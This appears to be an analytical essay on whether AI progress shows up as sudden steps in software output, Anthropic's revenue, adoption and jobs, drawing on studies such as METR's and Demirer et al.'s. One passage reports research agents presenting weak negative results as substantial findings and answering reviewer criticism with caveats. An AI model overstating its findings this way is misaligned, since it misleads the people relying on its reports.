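METR, a research organisation, measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours for a 50% success rate but less than half an hour for 80%. OpenAI's overhang report, which cites METR, says that by January 2026 leading models could "reliably" complete tasks of more than 30 minutes. Counting two-hour tasks as latent capability means including work that fails half the time.

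That work can still be worth having if errors are easy to spot. Suppose a person checks everything the AI produces and redoes the failures from scratch:

time saved = success rate × time to do the task by hand − time to check

If an AI succeeds at a two-hour task half the time, it saves an average of 45 minutes per attempt when checking its work takes 15 minutes, and nothing when checking takes an hour. A product that speeds up checking could therefore make more of the model's capability usable without making the model more reliable. Programmers already benefit because they can check code with automatic tests.

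The effect may be largest in software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast horizon is closer to hours or days. If that's right, people who can easily test the results will have far more usable capability than everyone else.

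OpenAI's own researchers know the models well and can build whatever tools they lack, so product gaps should hold them back less than almost anyone else. They find the models useful but still have to supervise them and often step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks and sessions with an uncertain outcome, and an AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded. Still, one correction during a day's work may take little effort, and success rates generally rose between January and July.

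Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested longer and less well-defined work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

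Many of the failures involved judgement. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers caught many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of their model budget unspent.

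The harness might have caused some of these failures. It could, for example, remind an agent how much time and money it has left. To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. That makes a large product overhang less likely for this kind of research, though two papers are a tiny sample and newer models have come out since. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor are co-authors, and the result suits their position. The team has published the reviews, along with the agents' full work on one of the papers, so others can judge for themselves.

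### Patel's missing abilities

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) dismisses slow diffusion as "cope" for what the models can't do. Borrowing a point from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants find work in an unfamiliar economy almost immediately, and that an AI with the same abilities could too. In an earlier post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he said that the biggest American companies hadn't rebuilt their work around AI because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of it, not because their managers were stodgy.

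The main ability Patel has in mind is learning on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a separate training process for every small task. A new colleague would learn the task from a little feedback. Most jobs contain many such tasks, which change from day to day.

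If he is right, the product overhang is small, and today's unused capability consists mostly of demonstrations that don't add up to a job.

His evidence from revenue is weaker. He says that firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI as capable as knowledge workers, and that AI companies' revenue falls short by four orders of magnitude. But Anthropic alone took in $9–10 billion in 2025, and even $9 trillion would be about a thousand times that. The corrected gap is still huge, but it shows that AI can't yet replace most workers, which few people dispute, rather than how much drafting, data analysis and other narrower work current models could do but aren't doing.

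The comparison with immigrants also leaves out much of what institutions do. A hospital that hires a foreign doctor can rely on existing rules for licensing, insurance, supervision and liability. People would have to work out most of those rules before a hospital could use an AI doctor, however well the AI learned. Missing abilities and slow institutions can both hold back the same task, so fixing only one might change very little.

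A harness can supply a little of the on-the-job learning that Patel says is missing. Astra improved so much on ARC-AGI-3 because the harness let it keep what it had worked out. But remembering the rules of a game until the end is far from learning a job over several months. Patel expects on-the-job learning to arrive in stages too, with rival companies copying each advance, and thinks reaching human level may take another five to ten years. So even on his account, its arrival may not produce a jump.

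### Thousands of ordinary tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied how AI improves across ordinary work. They distinguish a "crashing wave", in which a model quickly goes from nearly always failing at a type of task to nearly always succeeding, from a "rising tide", in which it gets steadily better at many tasks at once. The team works at MIT, with funding from an unnamed technology company and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder.

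They started from the O*NET database and used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. About 63% of the tasks qualified. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of about 150 words each, containing all the information a worker would need. The published results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models answered each example in up to 700 words, out of a pool of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

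People with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9 without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits, 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. The team discarded and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected because raters failed attention checks or showed other signs of carelessness. The final data included more than 60,000 ratings.

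Across all models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The share that a manager would accept ranged from about 50% for legal tasks to 69% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

In the MIT team's data, a task that took a person ten times as long was only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to get an acceptable answer. At that rate, a model that succeeds half the time on a one-hour task would succeed about 43% of the time on a ten-hour task. When Mertens and colleagues re-analysed METR's data, which consist mainly of software and research tasks, they found a much steeper decline, which implies about 25% on the ten-hour task. This suggests that AI progress is more abrupt on METR's tasks than on the MIT team's.

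In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded on more than 70%. Across tasks of different lengths, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that pace continues, the models will produce acceptable answers to 88–97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

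How much work is waiting for a product depends heavily on the success rate an employer demands, so the 60% alone doesn't measure it. At an 80% success rate, the longest tasks the best models could handle by late 2025 took a person only about five minutes.

The set-up also made the tasks easier than real ones. Each model received all the information it needed in one message, whereas at work someone has to find it. The models didn't have to open files, use other software or talk to anyone. Some examples represented days of human work, and a rater probably couldn't tell from 700 words whether a model had done several days' work properly. If raters scored long tasks too generously, the curve would look flatter than it is. The team checked whether errors in the estimated task lengths could explain the difference from METR's results, and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large.

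### Smooth capability and uneven impact

Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to go from poor to better than human on a large group of tasks within a year, which should give workers and governments time to adapt. Their conclusion is about capability, and they say they didn't measure adoption.

Their figures allow for a rather sudden change in use. They estimate that the length of task the best models can do at any given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, so it grows tenfold in about nine months. Most of the tasks in the survey take a person between one and ten hours. If every employer started using AI for a task once AI succeeded at it 80% of the time, most of these tasks would reach that point within a span of about nine months. Yet the success rate on any one task would have risen slowly, taking almost three years to go from 60% to 80%.

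This happens because task length makes little difference. When a model does about equally well on short and long tasks, its success rates on all of them approach the employer's standard together. In practice, tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and employers have different standards, so the change would take longer. It would also start earlier wherever people use AI for help and correct its mistakes. Even so, gradual improvement can make AI usable for many tasks in the same year if those tasks require about the same level of capability.

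Products also come out on particular days. If models gain one unit of useful capability every month but developers wait a year between releases of harnesses that can use it, users get twelve units at once. How soon that has an impact then depends on how long adoption takes.

Employment could respond even less smoothly. Massenkoff and McCrory cite work by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb suggesting that AI may affect employment in some kinds of job only once it has reached every task in the job. AI could then take over nine of a job's ten tasks with little effect on the number of workers, and jobs would disappear only when it took over the tenth.

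## Did coding agents change software in a step?

Software development is the best place to look for a step. AI is better at programming than at most other work, few laws restrict how programmers use it, and much of what they do leaves a dated public record. Many programmers also say they experienced a step in the last weeks of 2025.

### What programmers noticed

In October 2025 Karpathy expected AI's effects on GDP to spread out over many years. By late February he thought that programming, at least, had changed abruptly. Coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", he wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reprinted. He credited better models that could keep working coherently through long tasks.

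Others put the change in November. Willison (2026), in *The A.I. Disruption We've Been Waiting for Has Arrived*, quotes the writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy. Ford found AI coding tools useful but clumsy until that month, when Claude Code became able to work for an hour and produce a whole website, flawed but credible. He says he would have paid $25,000 to have his own site rebuilt, and would once have charged $350,000 for a data conversion he did for a friend. Those prices reflect what such work used to cost, and the new value Ford produced may be less than their $375,000 total, since the friend would probably never have paid $350,000.

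In *November Inflection*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2026) credits the change to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, giving Opus 4.5 more of the credit, and says both came out in November. But Epoch AI dates GPT-5.2 to 11 December, so it can't explain what people noticed in November, though it may have contributed to the change Karpathy dates to December. Fowler quotes Willison's explanation, which fits the adoption threshold: the models improved only incrementally but crossed "an invisible capability line", which opened up much harder problems.

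Some accounts describe a less abrupt change. Fowler also quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last code by hand in late 2025 but didn't realise it at the time. In The Roots of Progress' *As we may vibe*, Jason Crawford, a former software engineer, says that in early 2025 he used AI to write a script that charted his workouts, and had to direct the coding in detail. By early 2026 he could describe an app and leave the coding to Claude Code. He thinks agents crossed a tipping point late in 2025, but his two examples would also fit steady improvement.

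These people are all experienced, keen on the tools and used to writing in public, and someone who noticed no change that winter had less reason to post about it. They also read one another's writing. Still, several of them did quite different work and dated the change to nearly the same weeks, which is decent evidence that it was sudden among people like them.

### A better model in an existing product

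If a product overhang caused the change, a new product should have arrived just before it. The release dates don't fit this prediction well. The table's dates for Claude come from *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Code, as a research preview | Product |
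| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Code 2.0 | Model and product |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Model |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Model |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Model |

Claude Code had been public for nine months when Opus 4.5 came out. A better model in an existing product therefore explains the timing at least as well as a new product making use of capability that models already had, and probably better. That explanation also fits the way small gains in reliability compound over long jobs.

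The product still mattered. Fowler credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness", and a programmer who had to copy code in and out of a chat window would have gained much less from the same model. Anthropic also kept improving the harness, so some of what people noticed in November may have come from the second version of Claude Code, released two months earlier. To separate the model's effect from the harness's, someone would have to run Opus 4.5 in the original Claude Code, and an older model in the November version, on the same tasks.

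Fowler adds a third cause, the Christmas break, when people who had been too busy to try the new models had time. A holiday makes people adopt a tool sooner and, more importantly, at the same time. Programmers who would otherwise have tried an agent at different times over the next six months all tried one in the same fortnight. This may be why Karpathy remembers December rather than November. But there was a Christmas break in 2024 too, so the holiday can only have amplified another cause.

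The holiday also makes the data harder to read. Companies produce less code in late December and more in January, so an analyst who compares the two months will find a jump every year.

Cowork, which Anthropic launched on 12 January 2026, is a closer match to a product overhang. It brings the same approach to general office work. According to O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026), in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, four engineers built it in ten days on Claude Code's architecture, and Claude Code wrote most of the program. Opus 4.5 was already on sale, so the main thing missing was the product. The speed of the build also suggests that such an overhang won't last long once a capable company notices it.

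### Claude's share of public code

In February 2026, O'Laughlin and colleagues estimated that Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits (sets of changes that a programmer saves together) on GitHub. They expected the share to pass 20% of daily commits by the end of the year. It would have to double roughly every five months to do so, which is steep growth rather than a step.

The 4% can't show a jump in output, because Claude Code's share started from zero and can rise without any extra work getting done. If a programmer used to make ten commits a day by hand and now makes the same ten with Claude Code, its share of their commits goes from 0% to 100%.

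Claude's commits are also easy to miscount. Khosravani and Mockus looked for traces of agents in a database of more than 180 million code repositories, the folders where programmers keep their projects. In data up to autumn 2025, a search for Claude's own account found 28,154 commits. Adding the signatures that Claude Code leaves in commit messages raised the count to 850,157, about thirty times as many. An analyst who switched from the first method to the second between two readings would see an enormous step even if Claude's use had not changed. Some agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, barely appear in commit counts, even though Codex is the largest agent by pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a programmer submits for others to check and merge.

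Monthly commits from all detectable agents rose from 75,000 in December 2024 to 320,000 by mid-2025, doubling about every three months well before Opus 4.5 was released. Part of the rise comes from the database covering more repositories, but many people evidently found agents worth using for something, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents didn't work before December 2025.

The same database doesn't reliably show what happened over the winter. Its April 2026 edition contains 886,122 commits by Claude Code, only 4% more than the autumn edition. Growth can hardly have stopped just as programmers were reporting a breakthrough, so the later scan, which used different files, probably missed many commits.

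### A company that set out to double its output

A study by He and colleagues had much better data, though from only one company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software firm told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The firm paid for AI coding tools without limits. The study followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using company records of who used which tool and when.

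The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That rise might have been sudden at any of three dates.

Output barely changed in the month of the announcement. It jumped by about 12% when a developer first used an AI tool, then kept growing. In one set of estimates, it reached about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and twice that earlier level after nine. Some of this growth reflects a rise across the whole firm. The main estimate in He et al., which compares developers only with colleagues in the same month, puts the gain by April 2026 at 1.46 times.

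Most of the gain was associated with practice. In the reported figures, each doubling of a developer's accumulated AI-written code was associated with about 3% more pull requests. That doesn't prove practice caused the gain, because developers who produce more code also accumulate more of it.

Developers adopted AI in different months, so in the company's total their 12% jumps blur into a smooth ramp, as in the lag model.

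The remaining possible explanation is a new model. The share of pull requests that the firm labels as AI-written climbed from almost nothing to around 90%, with the steepest rise after Opus 4.5, which seems to support the programmers' stories. But He and colleagues also tried to estimate each release's effect on the number of pull requests, after allowing for practice, and the results made no sense.

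| Date tested | Estimated immediate change in pull requests |
|---|---|
| August 2025 (no release) | −21% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −12% |
| Opus 4.5 | −19% |
| Opus 4.6 | +85% |

The placebo date in August showed an effect as large as those of two real releases. Output climbed steeply in early 2026, but every release coincided with developers using the tools far more, so nobody can tell from these data how much of the climb came from better models. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and no single release stands out in that rise.

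The records also don't show whether the climb was a step. They end in April 2026, while output was still high, so the climb could have been a jump to a new level or growth that had sped up. Either way, reaching the target took ten months under nearly ideal conditions.

The extra pull requests seem to have been real work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had split up their work to meet the target. New features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. These figures don't measure the code's value, and AI may need more lines to do the same thing.

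### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) trace the effect through to finished software. They combine public GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. The tools include autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work on a task independently and then submit a pull request.

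Developers who don't appear to use AI may be using it privately, so Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. But anything else that changed over the year could then be mistaken for an effect of the tool. People may also take up a tool because they are about to start a big project. To check for that, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on coding tools that don't use AI.

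The effect shrinks at almost every stage. This table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool.

| What they counted | After adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Narayanan and Kapoor mixed two of these estimates when they compared an eightfold rise in code with a 30% rise in releases. The eightfold rise is the estimate for agents that work alongside the programmer, and those agents alone raised releases by only 20%. The 30% rise in releases goes with the seventeenfold rise in code. With the correct pairs, Amdahl's law implies that coding took up 19% or 24% of developers' time before AI, instead of 26%. Their argument still holds, and the gain shrinks slightly more between code and releases than they said.

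Demirer and colleagues report that the effects track the timing of major model launches. This somewhat supports the view that better models drove the increase more than new products did, though new models and products sometimes arrived together.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome, less at Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. The rise began several months too early for Opus 4.5 to have caused it. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of them never find even a modest audience. Either the extra apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet, and the researchers can't tell which.

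Downloads may be an unfair test. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, consumer apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention, whereas companies can keep finding new processes to run with software. Demirer and colleagues' data leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other companies, as well as programs with a single user. Crawford made his daughter an arithmetic game and Ford revived side projects he had neglected for a decade, and such work may never produce a release or a download.

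So finished output has probably risen by more than these figures suggest. But release counts would have to understate finished output by a very large margin for it to have risen as much as code. The gradual view predicts this pattern of a jump in code without a similar jump in finished software. The 30% is also an average over people who adopted at different times, so it doesn't show whether releases across the industry ever rose suddenly.

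### How much faster do programmers work?

METR ran the best-known experiment on this between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR no longer treats it as current.

A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) now estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are uncertain, and AI could have slowed either group by up to 9%.

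METR thinks its study understates the true gain because some developers withheld tasks or declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants kept some tasks out of the study so that they wouldn't have to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Among those who declined to take part, a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may explain some of the refusals. The developers' reluctance suggests that programmers had come to depend on agents by the end of 2025. The study can't show when this change happened, because METR pooled tasks from before and after November.

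In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. Looking back, respondents put it at 1.3 times the value without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Those answers imply a 54% rise in the first year and a 25% rise in the second, so respondents weren't expecting a second jump. They reported a larger gain in speed, with a median speedup of 3 times, which fits the attenuation that Demirer and colleagues found.

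The survey's absolute figures are doubtful. Its figure of 1.3 for March 2025 falls within the period when METR's experiment, with different participants, found that AI slowed people down. METR's own staff, who know how far people can misjudge their own speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Programmers' jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor gathered the evidence on employment in a June 2026 essay. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" is a reason. In the first full year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers laid off in the state over the period.

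This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it covers one state and all occupations, and a company may have reasons not to tick the box. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may under-report, but they also found that companies exaggerate AI's part in layoffs in public statements. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February, its founder, Jack Dorsey, cited the improvement in models in late 2025, but the company had also more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure.

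Companies can lay off workers because they expect AI to do the work, before it does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% said they had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they had already introduced. A sudden fall in jobs would therefore not prove that AI had suddenly become able to do them.

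By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, layoffs are also a poor way to detect a sudden drop in demand for engineers, because firms that need fewer people mostly hire fewer. Even when demand drops abruptly, headcount then falls gradually. For example, if a firm suddenly needs 20% fewer engineers and 10% of them leave each year, it will take just over two years to reach its new size if it stops hiring and fires nobody.

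A study by Federal Reserve economists is a better guide. As Narayanan and Kapoor report it, the number of people in software jobs is still growing, but since ChatGPT's release it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, that would leave about 9% fewer jobs than there would have been without AI. The study doesn't cover the self-employed, and some programmers may have left to start their own companies.

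That effect is sizeable, and larger than "AI hasn't replaced software engineers" might suggest. But it is an average over the years since late 2022, so it can't show whether there was a sudden change in the winter of 2025. A few months of later data wouldn't be enough either if firms adjust through hiring.

### Permanent bottlenecks or passing delays?

The gap between code and releases could mean that people are a lasting bottleneck in making software, so better coding agents will never increase finished output much more. It could also mean that people haven't yet adapted to their tools, and much of the missing output is still to come.

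Demirer and colleagues lean towards the first. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. With that value, if the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces:

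(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3) times as much

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the one before it. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%.

But this limit assumes that people put no more effort into the later stages than before. Demirer and colleagues make that assumption because the full problem, in which developers reallocate their time, has no simple solution. If programmers double the effort at the next stage by checking code instead of writing it, ten times as much code raises output to about 2.5 times its earlier level, instead of 1.26 times. The estimate therefore shows that additional code raises output more when human effort also increases, but it doesn't show that human effort will stay fixed.

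Later tools have turned hardly any more of their extra code into releases than earlier ones did. If bottlenecks were loosening, the difference should be larger. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, so on a logarithmic scale the rise in releases was 8% as large as the rise in code. For all three tools together, it was 9%. This favours the first reading, although a delay longer than the period over which Demirer and colleagues follow each developer would look the same for every tool.

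Code review gives the opposite impression. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs. These figures show that the firm bypassed careful reviews rather than people getting faster at them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
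| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

So what looked like a human bottleneck eased within months because the company chose to rely on it less. Developers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, and they weren't unusually likely to follow AI-written code with bug fixes. But those are early signs, and they wouldn't include faults that take a year to appear.

Other organisations seem to be going the same way, less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. It reports traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period, which is a minimum for AI use. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without AI traces, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with them. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few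 prolific people probably account for it. Among the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before any traces of AI, so these people were already skipping reviews.

Deciding what to build may be a harder limit to overcome. Willison, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, said that AI now helps him decide and verify too, but that his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problem and the agents' solution. Crawford found that reviewing the work of three or four simultaneous agents and choosing what came next took all his attention. Faster agents bring people to these limits of understanding and attention sooner.

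Old code is a more temporary obstacle. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from chance. The older repositories are comparable to factories built for steam. The company went from about 500 repositories to more than 1,000 in a little over two years, so a growing share of its work should happen in newer code, where AI helps most. This part of the delay will pass only as fast as companies replace their software, which they do much more slowly than AI companies release models.

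## Do revenue, adoption, jobs and productivity show steps?

An AI company's revenue can respond to a new product within days, while national productivity may take years. A launch that doubles revenue may not be visible in productivity data, so it makes sense to start with the measures closest to the product and work outwards.

### Anthropic's burst of growth

Anthropic is a good company to test because it sells Claude Code and has announced its revenue unusually often. Most of the announcements give a run rate. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company calculates this by scaling the last 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscription charges up to a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). No outsider has verified the result. A run rate reflects a change within weeks, but a few unusually busy weeks can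 also inflate it.

The growth rate between two readings is:

monthly growth = ln(later run rate ÷ earlier run rate) ÷ months between them

A step would raise this number for a few months, after which it would return to roughly its old value.

| Date | Run rate | Monthly growth since the previous row | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | | |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 0.18 | 3.8 months |
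| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.31 | 2.2 months |
| 6 April | $30 billion | 0.44 | 1.6 months |
| Mid-May | $47 billion | 0.35 | 2.0 months |
| End of July | $65 billion | 0.13 | 5.4 months |
| 30 September | $71 billion | 0.04 | 16 months |
| 31 October | $81 billion | 0.13 | 5.4 months |

Willison collected several of Anthropic's own statements from the spring. Reuters got the July figure from a single unnamed source. The last two figures come from the filing, as reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Several figures are minimums, such as "surpassed $30 billion". The mid-May date is a guess, because Anthropic said only that it had passed $47 billion earlier that month.

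The growth rate more than doubled between the end of 2025 and April, then fell below its 2025 level by the summer. Whether this burst counts as a step depends on which earlier trend we compare it with. If the average growth of 2025 had continued, the run rate would have been about $20 billion in mid-May and $56 billion at the end of October. The actual run rate was 2.3 times as high in mid-May, but only 1.4 times as high at the end of October.

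But growth had already been slowing during 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) gives a run rate of $4 billion for July 2025, which implies monthly growth of about 0.21 before then and 0.15 afterwards. Revenue was 2.7 times what that slower trend implied in May and still 2.1 times in October. The burst left Anthropic about five months ahead of this trend, but only two months ahead in the first comparison.

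Anthropic's quarterly revenue gives a third answer. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) has the early figures, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) has the later ones.

| Quarter | Booked revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| Second, 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
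| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | 78% |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | About 84% a quarter, over two quarters |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Between the first and third quarters of 2025, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 93% a quarter. At that pace it would have reached about $19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than it did. On this comparison, the surge in early 2026 made up for the slowdown in late 2025 but didn't produce a lasting jump. Three quarters of a young company's revenue are a poor baseline, but any other available baseline for Anthropic would be poor too, because its growth has never been steady.

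Some accounts exaggerate the burst. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026) says Amodei told CNBC that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter. But the run rate roughly tripled in that quarter. Tripling every quarter for a year would multiply it by 81, so the 80-fold figure must be an annualised rate.

### What else could explain the burst

Anthropic launched Cowork in January and Claude Opus 4.6 in February, while growth was speeding up, so revenue data can't separate the new product's effect from the new model's. In its filing, Anthropic attributes the growth to rising demand for its models, adoption by businesses, and products such as Claude Code and Cowork, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

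Most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers spending more. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which tracks spending by existing customers, was about 900% at the end of September, meaning those customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue over the preceding twelve months grew about thirteenfold, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, existing customers account for about two thirds of the growth. A company can raise its spending on AI quickly once it has approved the supplier, and an agent that works for hours uses much more computing than a chatbot that answers a question. Revenue can therefore surge while the number of firms using AI rises slowly.

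*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), *The New York Times*'s account of the filing, reports that five unnamed customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or more than $8 billion. As in Gabaix's argument about large firms, a decision by one of them could move the total noticeably. But smaller customers multiplied too, and the number spending at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. Many of these will be existing customers who crossed the $100,000 line, so the count partly measures the same rise in spending.

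The supply of computing power may also have shaped the revenue curve. Anthropic lists a shortage of it among its main risks, and a company that can't serve all its customers will grow when new computers arrive, whether or not it has just launched a product. In the third quarter, Anthropic paid for a lot of expensive short-term computing capacity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the $30 billion run rate in April, it also announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of capacity. That capacity takes time to build, so the deal can't explain the spring's revenue growth, but it shows how closely Anthropic's sales depend on building data centres.

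Lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%, compared with 144% in the previous quarter.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. October's growth of about 14% supports Mowshowitz's expectation, though one month isn't much evidence. The run rate would multiply by 4.7 in a year at October's pace, but by only 2.4 at the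 average pace since July. Tripling each year, which is between those two rates, would count against the gradual view if it continued once revenue reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Did Anthropic take the sales from OpenAI?

Industry revenue would show whether Anthropic only drew customers from OpenAI, but reports of OpenAI's revenue conflict. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, while PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gave a run rate near $50 billion in October. Both figures are well above the roughly $20 billion OpenAI reported for the end of 2025.

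Even with the lower figure, the two companies' combined run rate rose from about $29 billion to $131 billion in ten months. Monthly growth was about 0.15, compared with 0.12 during 2025. So most of the spending behind Anthropic's surge was new to these two companies. The combined growth looks much steadier than Anthropic's, but we have too few OpenAI readings to rule out a burst that started and ended between them.

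### ChatGPT's users after the launch

ChatGPT's growth looks much smoother after the jump in its first two months. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The three doublings took roughly 10, 6 and 7.5 months.

OpenAI launched many products and models over those two years, including GPT-5 and its automatic switcher. None moved the weekly user count far enough from its path to show up in readings this far apart. A launch might have added 50 million users in a month without being visible here. The count also doesn't measure how the switcher affected people who already used ChatGPT.

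### A jump made by a questionnaire

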